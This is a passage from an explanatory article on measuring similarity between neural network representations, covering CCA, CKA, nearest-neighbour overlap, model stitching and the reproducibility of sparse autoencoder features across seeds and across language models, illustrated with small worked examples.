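|---|---|---|
| Black cat | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) |
| White cat | (2, −1) | (2.12, 0.71) |
| Black car | (−2, 1) | (−2.12, −0.71) |
| White car | (−2, −1) | (−0.71, −2.12) |

The rotation loses no information. Subtracting the first rotated unit from the second gives 1.41 for both black things and −1.41 for both white ones, so the next layer can recover the colour in a single step.

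### Matching units one by one

The strictest test matches the units of two networks one to one. We record the activations of every unit for the same inputs, calculate the correlation between each unit in one network and each unit in the other, and choose the pairs that give the highest total correlation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of this method from 2015. If two networks differ only in the order and scale of their units, every pair has a correlation of 1.

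In the rotated network, both units have a correlation of 0.89 with the original cat-or-car unit, and their correlations with the original colour unit are at most 0.45 in absolute value. The best pairing therefore has correlations of 0.89 and 0.45, an average of 0.67. The rotated network has no colour unit, but it still represents colour.

Single units may still deserve special attention in some layers. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so a layer that ends in ReLU can't generally produce a rotated version of its activations. But if features are directions that run across many units, matching single units between two networks will often miss features they share.

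### Allowing any invertible linear change

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares weighted sums of units instead of single units. We choose one weighted sum from each network so that the two have the highest possible correlation. We then choose another pair, each uncorrelated with the earlier sum from its own network, and continue until one network runs out of independent sums. In symbols, the i-th canonical correlation is

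ρᵢ = max corr(Xwᵢ, Yvᵢ)

where X and Y are tables of activations with one row for each input and one column for each unit, and wᵢ and vᵢ are the weights in the two sums. One common score is the average of these correlations. It is 1 for the rotated network, because weighted sums can recover both original units exactly.

CCA also gives a score of 1 if we stretch the space, for example by multiplying the original colour unit's activations by four. Dividing the unit's outgoing weights by four would cancel the change. This is the main argument for allowing any invertible linear change, meaning any reversible combination of rotating, stretching and slanting.

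Kornblith and colleagues give two arguments against ignoring so many changes. They prove that a test that ignores all of them can't distinguish representations once there are at least as many units as inputs. With the four pictures, for example, three units with independent patterns of activation can reproduce any pattern after we subtract each unit's average. Two such networks would therefore have a CCA score of 1 even if one sorted the pictures by colour and the other responded at random. This matters in practice because some image networks have layers with more units than there are training examples.

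The other argument for taking scale into account is based on how networks learn. Training is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and in simple cases it fits the directions of greatest variation first. Networks trained from different starting weights also tend to agree about which directions vary most, so a measure that ignores scale misses something they have in common.

### Centred kernel alignment

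Kornblith and colleagues therefore proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which allows rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, but not stretching in one direction. The linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are again the tables of activations, but with each column's average subtracted. The raised T means that we swap a table's rows and columns. To get each entry of YᵀX, we take one unit from each network, multiply their activations for each input and add up the products. The double bars mean that we square every entry in a table, add the squares and take the square root.

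For the original and rotated networks, the entries of YᵀX are 11.3, −2.8, 11.3 and 2.8, and their squares add up to 272. The entries of XᵀX are 16, 0, 0 and 4, and those of YᵀY are 10, 6, 6 and 10. The squared entries of each of these matrices also add up to 272, so CKA is 272 / (√272 × √272) = 1.

We would get the same result by measuring, within each network, how similar the activations are for every pair of pictures, and then comparing the two networks' sets of similarities. CKA therefore resembles Laakso and Cottrell's method, but it uses products of activations instead of distances.

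To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different starting weights. They assumed that each layer should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another network. CKA matched layers correctly 99.3 per cent of the time. Two versions of CCA did so 1.4 and 10.6 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among about ten layers.

CKA does less well on some other network designs. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, repeated the check with two kinds of image classifier. CKA found the corresponding layer 96 per cent of the time in ResNets, a common design that processes small patches of an image, but only 35 per cent of the time in vision transformers, which are closer to language models. Neighbouring layers in a transformer may be so alike that the check is unfair, but the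 result still shows that CKA's near-perfect score depended on the network's design.

### High CKA scores without much in common

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. For example, exchanging the original network's activations for the two cars gives the black car (−2, −1) and the white car (−2, 1). The second unit then no longer represents colour, because it is positive for the black cat and the white car. CKA with the original is still 256/272, or 0.94. The score stays high because the cat-or-car unit's activations are twice as large as the second unit's, and CKA raises that ratio to the fourth power.

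The effect can be so extreme in real networks that a high CKA score depends on a handful of images. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) examines very deep or wide networks in which many successive layers have high CKA scores with each other. In these networks, a few images produced much larger activations than the rest along a single direction. When one direction accounts for nearly all the variation in both layers, CKA measures little more than whether the layers agree along that direction.

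Some measures are less dominated by high-variance directions than CKA is. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compares CKA with a related score, normalised Bures similarity, by perturbing one direction at a time. The effect on CKA grew with the square of the variance in that direction, while the effect on Bures similarity grew in proportion to the variance. A direction with ten times the variance of another therefore counts about a hundred times as much in CKA and about ten times as much in Bures similarity.

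Using too few inputs also raises CKA scores. Two layers of 1,000 units, each filled with independent random numbers, have an expected CKA of about 0.91 when compared on 100 inputs and about 0.09 on 10,000. When there are many more dimensions than inputs, the points representing the inputs in each layer all lie at nearly the same distance from one another, which makes the two layers look alike.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports the same kind of inflation in several similarity scores and corrects for it by calibrating each score against the score unrelated representations would get. It also corrects for depth, because comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another and reporting only the best match gives deeper networks more chances to get a high score by luck.

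CKA can also be too low. Multiplying the original colour unit by four reduces CKA to 0.47, although the next layer can undo the scaling. Sixteen identical copies of the unit would have the same effect. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows more generally that unequal scaling, duplicated features and redundant features can all lower CKA even when two networks are exactly aligned by the paper's definition.

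### Comparing nearest neighbours

We can also ignore most distances and compare only which inputs lie closest together in each network. For each input, we list its k nearest neighbours in each network, where k is a number we choose, and calculate the share of neighbours that appear on both lists. The score is the average share over all inputs. The score doesn't change if we transform either network's space in a way that keeps each input's k nearest neighbours the same, even if the transformation bends the space or moves distant groups further apart.

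With k set to 1, each cat's nearest neighbour in the original network is the other cat, and each car's nearest neighbour is the other car. Rotating the space or exchanging the two cars doesn't change these pairs, but multiplying the colour unit by four does, because the black cat's nearest neighbour is then the black car.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that neighbour overlap and CKA can give different results even when two networks rank all the distances between inputs identically. Such networks have the same nearest neighbours, so they pass any overlap test, but they can fail a CKA test if one network stretches long distances more than short ones.

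### Which differences matter?

The table gives the score that each test assigns to the three altered networks when we compare them with the original:

| Change | Unit matching | CCA | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 45 degrees | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply colour by four | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Exchange the two cars | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 1 |

The tests disagree because each treats different changes as irrelevant, not because any score is miscalculated. Asking whether two networks have "the same representation" is therefore like asking whether two maps are the same without saying whether scale and orientation count. Kornblith and colleagues call measuring similarity "an ill-defined problem" because it isn't clear which aspects of a representation a score should focus on.

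Stich similarly argued that context decides how alike two people's states must be to count as the same belief. We can likewise choose a test to suit our purpose. A test of whether the next layer could recover the same information should ignore stretching, but a test of how well the information would survive a disturbance should take it into account. For example, subtracting 1.5 from the colour unit turns the original network's black cat white, but in the network with colour multiplied by four, the unit only falls from 4 to 2.5.

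It is hard to say which measure is best because there is no general ground truth for how similar two networks are. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of six tests for 24 similarity measures, using 14 network designs and seven sets of images, text or graphs. For these tests, they created groups of networks with known differences. In one test, they added an artificial clue to the training data that gave away the right answer, and varied how reliable the clue was. A good measure should give higher similarity scores to networks trained with equally reliable clues than to networks trained with clues of different reliability.

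Two of the other tests check whether a measure gives lower scores to networks whose accuracy or individual answers differ more. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that such a difference could come from the final classifier rather than the activations it receives. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) tested new measures on the benchmark and described the performance of similarity measures as "very task-dependent". A measure that detects reliance on artificial clues may therefore poorly predict whether two networks will give the same answers.

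### Putting one network's state to work in another

All of these scores are correlational, since they compare two networks' recorded activations without measuring what those activations cause. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can change the score even though it has no effect on the network's answers. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out that adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer would lower its CKA with the original layer, although the noise need not affect later layers.

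Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. We join the early layers of one trained network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver, with a small trainable layer between them. This layer, the stitch, usually computes only weighted sums plus constants. We train only the stitch to make the joined network give the right answers, and keep all the other layers fixed. The stitching penalty is the joined network's error minus the receiver's error when it uses its own early layers.

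The kind of stitch determines which differences we ignore. A stitch that can only reorder units ignores only differences in order, while a linear stitch can also undo the rotation of the four pictures or the stretching of the colour unit. A stitching result is always relative to a task. Suppose the two cars have changed places in the sender, and the receiver's late layers classify pictures as black or white by the sign of the original colour unit. No weighted sum of the sender's units is positive for both black things and negative for both white ones, so the joined network can get at most three of the four pictures right. If the receiver only had to tell cats from cars, the joined network would get all four right.

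Bansal and colleagues stitched together two ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on small photographs in ten classes. One had learned from labelled photographs, while the other had learned its features from unlabelled photographs by a method called SimCLR and used labels only to train a simple final classifier. The largest stitching penalty at any layer was 3 per cent, while CKA between the networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers. They concluded that the differences CKA detected were mostly in directions that don't matter for classifying the photographs.

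A control experiment used an untrained network with random weights as the sender, to check that the stitch was not simply learning the task. The penalty was high in the later layers, as hoped, but low in the earliest ones. A receiver can therefore do well with early layers that have learned nothing, so success with a later layer is better evidence of similarity.

### When the stitch does the work

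The random-network check didn't rule out every misleading success. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small ResNets could be highly accurate when a late layer of the sender fed a much earlier layer of the receiver. They suspected that the stitch was producing activations that differed from the receiver's usual ones but led to the same answers.

Balogh and Jelasity tested this idea by stitching networks to themselves. A layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer, and CKA and CCA always gave that result. Stitching did so for only 64 per cent of layers in ResNet-18 and 24 per cent in a vision transformer. They then trained detectors to recognise each layer's normal activations, and these usually flagged the stitched activations as abnormal. The stitch had produced unusual inputs that happened to make the receiver give the right answers.

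Another method, which Balogh and Jelasity call direct matching, trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own activations for the same pictures, without using the labels, and then tests the joined network's accuracy. With this method, every layer was most similar to itself. But the method can be too strict, because it penalises the stitch for failing to reproduce activations that the receiver never uses.

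In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed that stitching can succeed even when two networks rely on different information. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits by shape and another to recognise plain patches of colour. They then joined the colour network's early layers to the digit network's late layers with a stitch trained to pair each colour with a digit. The joined network classified the colour patches with 100 per cent accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99 per cent on digits.

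They also replaced the sender with random numbers grouped into one cluster per class. They fed these clusters into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was 97 per cent when the clusters entered before the third block of layers and 100 per cent when they entered at later points, compared with the network's 76 per cent on real photographs. The stitch only had to learn which cluster should produce which label, and nothing in the clusters represented a photograph.

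These experiments train the stitch on a new task, whereas Bansal and colleagues used the task that both networks had learned, so defenders of stitching can object to the comparison. Smith and colleagues also ran a test closer to the original method, using pictures in which each digit always had its own background colour. A network that had learned to use the colour still stitched successfully into one that had learned to use the shape, so successful stitching did not show that the two networks relied on the same feature. The colour network may have carried some information about shape that it didn't use, and the stitch may have passed it on.

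In another experiment, Smith and colleagues joined a digit network to itself and trained the stitch to turn each digit into the next, so that the network would classify a picture of a 0 as a 1. This also worked, especially at the later layers. A receiver can therefore perform well on a sender's state even if the stitch changes what that state represents.

Researchers disagree about failed stitches too. Balogh and Jelasity think a failure is good evidence that two networks are functionally different, because even a very permissive method could not connect them. Smith and colleagues reply that training may have failed to find a stitch that would have worked. A failure is more informative if researchers have tried several starting points and training settings for the stitch.

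Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a way to detect when the networks rely on different cues. For each training picture, they start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same activations in the sender as the original picture. They then train the stitch to make the joined network respond to these artificial pictures as the receiver does on its own. Finally, they measure how well the joined network agrees with the receiver on ordinary pictures.

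Suppose the sender recognises a red 7 only by its colour. An artificial picture could produce the same activations in the sender without containing anything shaped like a 7. A receiver that relies on shape would not normally call this picture a 7, so the stitch would not learn to translate "red" into "7". In experiments, this method corrected the kind of failure that Smith and colleagues had found. It also showed that ordinary image classifiers and classifiers trained to resist image changes designed to fool them are less similar than earlier stitching experiments had suggested. The experiments used only ResNet-18 image classifiers, so it is not yet clear how well the method works for language models.

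## Do the same neurons and features reappear when training is repeated?

CKA and stitching compare whole layers, but a researcher who has worked out what one part of a network represents also wants to know whether another network has the same part. Researchers check this by matching parts one at a time. They began with single units, often called neurons.

### Early comparisons of neurons

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues matched units across separately trained networks by correlating their activations. Some units matched a single unit in the other network. Others had no individual match but belonged to groups that covered the same subspace (set of directions in activation space) as a group in the other network.

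In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. (A circuit is a group of connected features that carries out part of a computation.) In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained from five different seeds and found that only a small percentage of the neurons recurred.

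This is weaker evidence against universality than it may seem, because matching single neurons can miss features that are directions across several units, as colour was in the rotated network. To test whether features are universal, researchers need a way to find these directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, called a dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as two steps:

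z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the activation vector of the network under study. The encoder turns h into z, which has one number for each direction in the dictionary. The function σ prevents these numbers from being negative and sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number, then adds the results and a constant to get the reconstruction ĥ.

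Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to α times the total activation of the dictionary's directions. Suppose h is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could reconstruct h exactly with activations of 3 and 4 on the first two directions, or with an activation of 5 on the third alone. If α is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single direction.

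Many recent SAEs replace the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest numbers in z and sets the rest to zero. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, the dictionary had 16,384 directions, of which 64 were active at a time.

Researchers call each direction in the dictionary, together with its activation, a feature. But an SAE's training also starts from random weights, so we can't assume that every direction in its dictionary is a feature of the network it describes.

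### Repeating the SAE or repeating the network

Training two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same network tests whether the method gives consistent results, since any difference in the features they find can't come from the network. Training SAEs on two different networks tests universality, which is whether the networks learn the same features, but a mismatch could come from either the networks or the SAEs.

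In either case, we can't simply compare the first feature in one dictionary with the first in the other, because the order is arbitrary. For two SAEs on the same network, researchers measure the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They then look for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Here are some made-up values:

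| | Feature 1 in SAE B | Feature 2 in SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 in SAE A | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Feature 2 in SAE A | 0.90 | 0.30 |

If we first paired the two most similar features, the leftover pair would have a similarity of only 0.30, for a total of 1.25. The other pairing totals 1.70, so it is the better assignment. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the best assignment for dictionaries with thousands of features.

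This method gives every feature a partner, however poor the match, so researchers also set a minimum similarity. Paulo and Belrose (2025) used 0.7 in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched the features twice, once by the decoder directions, which determine what each feature adds to the reconstruction, and once by the encoder directions, which determine what activates it. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

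### Two SAEs on one network

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs received the same text in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

Some of the unmatched features had clear interpretations. Paulo and Belrose automatically generated a description of each feature and scored, from 0 to 1, how well it predicted which texts would activate the feature. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The feature's assigned partner had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

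Training more SAEs recovered some of the missing features, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a network's activations, but not a complete list of the features the network uses.

This limits what we can learn about universality from separate SAEs. Even if two networks had exactly the same features, SAEs trained on them separately would probably leave many features unmatched.

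### What happens to the missing features?

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs. About 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

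Removing stable features did far more damage than removing unstable ones, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced its own activations. This was true even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable features being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

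But two SAEs can capture the same information without sharing any features. Suppose part of a network's activation space is a plane, and SAE A covers it with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. It needs at least three directions because feature activations can't be negative. SAE B uses directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each SAE can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, but none of their features match, because the closest directions in the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of only 0.5.

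Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something similar happens in GPT-2. Together, the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and they occupied much the same region in each SAE. The researchers then tested the idea on artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds nearly always found the other 80 features, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this shows a shared region can produce unstable features, but does not show that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

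When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, which supports the view that these features reflect something GPT-2 learned. Automatic descriptions of the random network's features could still get high scores. A convincing description of a feature is therefore poor evidence that a trained network contains it, and reappearance across seeds is a useful additional check.

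### Why the percentages vary so much

The kind of SAE makes a large difference. These are some results from Gerasimov and colleagues for SAEs of the same size on the same layer of GPT-2. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature and set any activation below it to zero.

| Kind of SAE | Average active features | Variation explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
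| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE had the least accurate reconstructions but the most reproducible features. Its reproducibility may help explain why some earlier studies found that SAEs with different seeds shared over 90 per cent of their features. Paulo and Belrose note that those studies used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries than their own.

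Training the TopK SAEs for longer reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share then levelled off and was still about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens (words or word fragments).

The amount of training data also affects how many features reappear. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller samples of activations with one trained on 500 million. For one kind of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the proportion of features that strictly matched the larger run rose from 2 per cent with 5 million activations to 29 per cent with 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million reconstructed activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found reproducible features.

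Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it will converge on the same features as the data grows. One condition is that the best dictionary is unique, apart from the order of its features. If many dictionaries work equally well, as they can when features lie in a plane, more data won't necessarily make the SAEs learn the same features.

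### Do larger dictionaries find fewer reproducible features?

Larger dictionaries usually share a smaller percentage of their features, but this can be misleading. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds on Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns each text into a single vector. They matched the decoder directions one to one, again with a minimum similarity of 0.7:

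| Features in each SAE | Features with a match | Percentage matched |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The percentage fell, but the number of matched features rose 38-fold. Peng and colleagues explain this with a theory in which a model's representations are sums of "atomic" features. According to the theory, a small SAE finds the atomic features that occur most often in the training texts, and larger SAEs also find less common ones. Two large SAEs would then share the common features and differ mainly in the rare ones.

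The theory predicts that features from a small SAE should reappear in larger ones. About 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. This held for both the Gemini model and a second embedding model, Nemotron. In most of the SAEs, more common features were more likely to reappear.

SAEs trained on different collections of text should also share the features that are common in both collections. Peng and colleagues found that such SAEs shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which activations vary most. At most 15 per cent of its directions matched, and usually far fewer, so the SAEs' agreement probably doesn't come only from similarity between the texts.

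A feature can also disappear at one dictionary size and return at another. A small SAE had a feature for words beginning with "a". A larger one had separate features for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap" but no general one, and the largest had both the general feature and the specific ones. The general feature didn't disappear when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use more features at once, so too tight a limit on active features may have caused the disappearance.

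These results support the idea that SAEs find a common core of features, but they don't show that every feature has a unique identity. Peng and colleagues prove that only one efficient dictionary exists if its atoms meet certain conditions, one of which is that no small group of them can cancel out. Directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees add up to zero, so the proof doesn't apply to features arranged like that. The proof could therefore hold for the stable features in GPT-2 but not apply to some of the unstable ones. The experiments used embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the inner layers of language models next.

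Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, increased the share of features that reappear by penalising large weights when training TopK SAEs. They used three seeds and Pythia-70M, a smaller relative of the model that Paulo and Belrose studied. Under the strict rule that the encoder and decoder must agree, shared features rose from less than 2 per cent to about 35 per cent of live features (those that had not collapsed during training).

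Much of this gain came from having fewer features in total. In one comparison, the penalty reduced the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699. The proportion shared rose from 2 to 35 per cent, but the number shared rose only from about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty helps mainly by finding a suitable dictionary size. They did not test this by training an ordinary SAE with about as many features as survived the penalty.

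Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Two studies applied nearly the same strict rule to related models. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features, while Jedryszek and Crook, without the penalty, found that they shared less than 2 per cent.

### Do matched features have the same effect?

Two features can add the same direction to a network's activations but respond to different things, such as different parts of an image. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its match in another SAE. He used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn an image into vectors. He removed one feature's contribution at a particular layer, ran the rest of the network and recorded the change in the output. He then did the same with the matching feature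 and calculated

error = ‖second change − first change‖² / ‖first change‖²

with the top and bottom each summed over 500 images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. For example, a second change in the same direction as the first but half as large would just pass.

Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings. The second column counts the pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities were both above 0.7:

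| Network and layer | Pairs above 0.7 | Pairs that passed | Percentage of all 2,560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE | 2,016 | 1,790 | 70% |

No pair passed when Li matched trained features with those of an SAE whose decoder directions stayed random, or when he shuffled the matches among trained features. The pairs that did pass are therefore good evidence that two SAEs can find features with the same effect.

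Every pair that passed was above 0.7 on both measures, but many pairs above 0.7 failed, including 208 of the 512 at layer 6 of DINOv2. A rule like Paulo and Belrose's can therefore overstate how many features two SAEs share, if sharing a feature means that both versions have the same effect on the network.

We can see why by comparing what the two features add to the activations at the layer where they are removed. Li shows that the error there is

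1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the similarity of the features' activations across all the image patches, and r is the overall strength of the second feature divided by that of the first. If the directions are identical and the features are equally strong, c and r are both 1. If ρ is 0.8, the error is then 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is too high to pass.

This calculation at the layer predicted nearly all the results at the output. One exception was a pair with an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, on images that Li had not used to select that pair. The later layers had made a fairly small difference larger.

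Most failures to find a good match can't be explained by a feature splitting into several features in the other SAE. Li tested this by replacing the match with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE. Among pairs that were not above 0.7 on both measures, at most 11 passed in any setting.

This result is compatible with the finding that unstable features occupy a shared region. In the plane example, SAE B's directions at 60 and 300 degrees add up to SAE A's direction at 0 degrees. But SAE B uses its 60-degree feature to reconstruct a point at 150 degrees, and SAE A doesn't use its 0-degree feature for that point. Removing SAE B's two features would therefore change the network's activations in cases where removing SAE A's feature would not.

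### Matching features between different networks

The Gemini embedding model produces vectors of 3,072 numbers, and Nemotron produces vectors of 4,096. Researchers can't measure an angle between directions in spaces of different sizes, so they usually compare features from different networks by correlating the features' activations on the same texts.

Peng and colleagues did this with about 89 million texts and an SAE of 131,072 features for each model. About 11,000 features, or 8 per cent, had a one-to-one match with a correlation of at least 0.7. At a minimum correlation of 0.5, the number rose to about 27,000, or 21 per cent. Some of the shared features were specific, such as those for trade tariffs and protectionism, trigonometric half-angle identities, and species of milkvetch.

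These matches are evidence for universality, because the features come from different models and the SAEs were trained separately. The unmatched features are much weaker evidence against it, because two SAEs a quarter of this size, both trained on the Gemini model, already differed in nearly half their features. To find out how much of the mismatch comes from the models, we would also need to run the same correlation test on two full-size SAEs trained on one model.

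Lan, Torr and colleagues compared SAE features across language models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, the features covered similar spaces even in different models. But Ognev, Vasson and colleagues point out in *SharedSAE* (2026) that this kind of matching finds partners for only a minority of individual features. The spaces covered by two SAEs on the same network can also be more alike than their individual features.

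### Training one dictionary on several networks

We can avoid matching separate dictionaries by training a single one on several networks at once. A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues described in 2024, learns one dictionary from the activations of several layers or models. Researchers mostly use crosscoders to compare a model with a further-trained version of itself. A feature used almost entirely by one model suggests a difference between the two.

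Universal SAEs, which Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues developed for vision networks in 2025, also give each network its own encoder and decoder. For each batch of training examples, one randomly chosen network's encoder produces the feature activations, and every decoder is trained to reconstruct its own network's activations from them. A dog feature, for instance, would have one activation for a given picture but a different direction in each network.

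Training a joint dictionary can also create some of the agreement that researchers want to measure. If the networks' activations jointly determine which features are active, the same features are active in every network by design. Ognev and colleagues found that features from SPARC, one such method, correlated more strongly between models than features from their own method, SharedSAE, when the active features were selected jointly, but less strongly when they were selected from each model's activations separately.

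SharedSAE trains one dictionary on four language models from different families: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each has about a billion weights. The models divide text into tokens differently, so Ognev and colleagues first cut each text at points where the tokens of all four end together. Training then works as follows:

1. Each model's encoder turns its activations into a list of feature activations.
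2. About half the time, the method rescales the four lists, adds them and selects the features with the highest totals. Otherwise, it selects the most active features from one randomly chosen model.
3. Each decoder learns to reconstruct its model's activations from that model's list, and also from the lists of the other three.

When features were selected separately for each model, the joint dictionary accounted for an average of 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 83 per cent for a separate SAE on each model. On average, about 59 of the 128 most active features in each model for the same piece of text were shared by all four models.

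Training rewards this agreement, so the agreement doesn't show that the models would have the same features if we studied them separately. Ognev and colleagues therefore froze the dictionary and connected models that weren't used to create it, training only a new encoder and decoder for each. Qwen3.5-2B, whose design differs considerably from the original four, reached 97 per cent of the reconstruction quality of its own separate SAE. Hunyuan-1.8B, from another company, did slightly better with the shared dictionary than with its own SAE.

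This is stronger evidence of common structure, but the new encoder still learns to select the same features as the original models. Its success shows that the new model's activations contain the information needed to select those features. The model itself may not use that information in the same way, which is also true when a probe or stitch succeeds.

Descriptions of the features also carried over to other models. Ognev and colleagues tested only the features whose description fitted at least one of the four models with a score of at least 0.9, which were about 17 per cent of the total. Across all four models, these descriptions had an average score of 0.85. Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought their animal networks lacked projectable features, but these features are projectable, because we can use what we learn about one model to predict when the feature will be active in another.

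The features' effects matched less closely. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each labelled feature influences a model's output, and these scores correlated at only 0.48 on average between models. In some examples, adding the same feature to each model's activations shifted all their outputs towards the same concept. Features that detected particular tokens never had this effect. The researchers conclude that the models share features but partly differ in what they compute with them.

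## Do networks that give the same answers compute them in the same way?

Nobody can yet write out everything a language model computes with its features, so researchers who want to compare whole computations use networks small enough to analyze completely. They often train them on modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because we start again after 12.

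### Two ways to add hours

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods that trained networks use for these sums. Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. We can put 0 (the same as 12) at (1, 0) and go round anticlockwise, 30 degrees for each hour. Then 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1).

The clock method adds the angles. 300 and 90 make 390, which is a full turn plus 30 degrees, and the number at 30 degrees is 1. The network works with coordinates, not angles, so it needs the standard formulas for the sum of two angles:

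cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, as expected.

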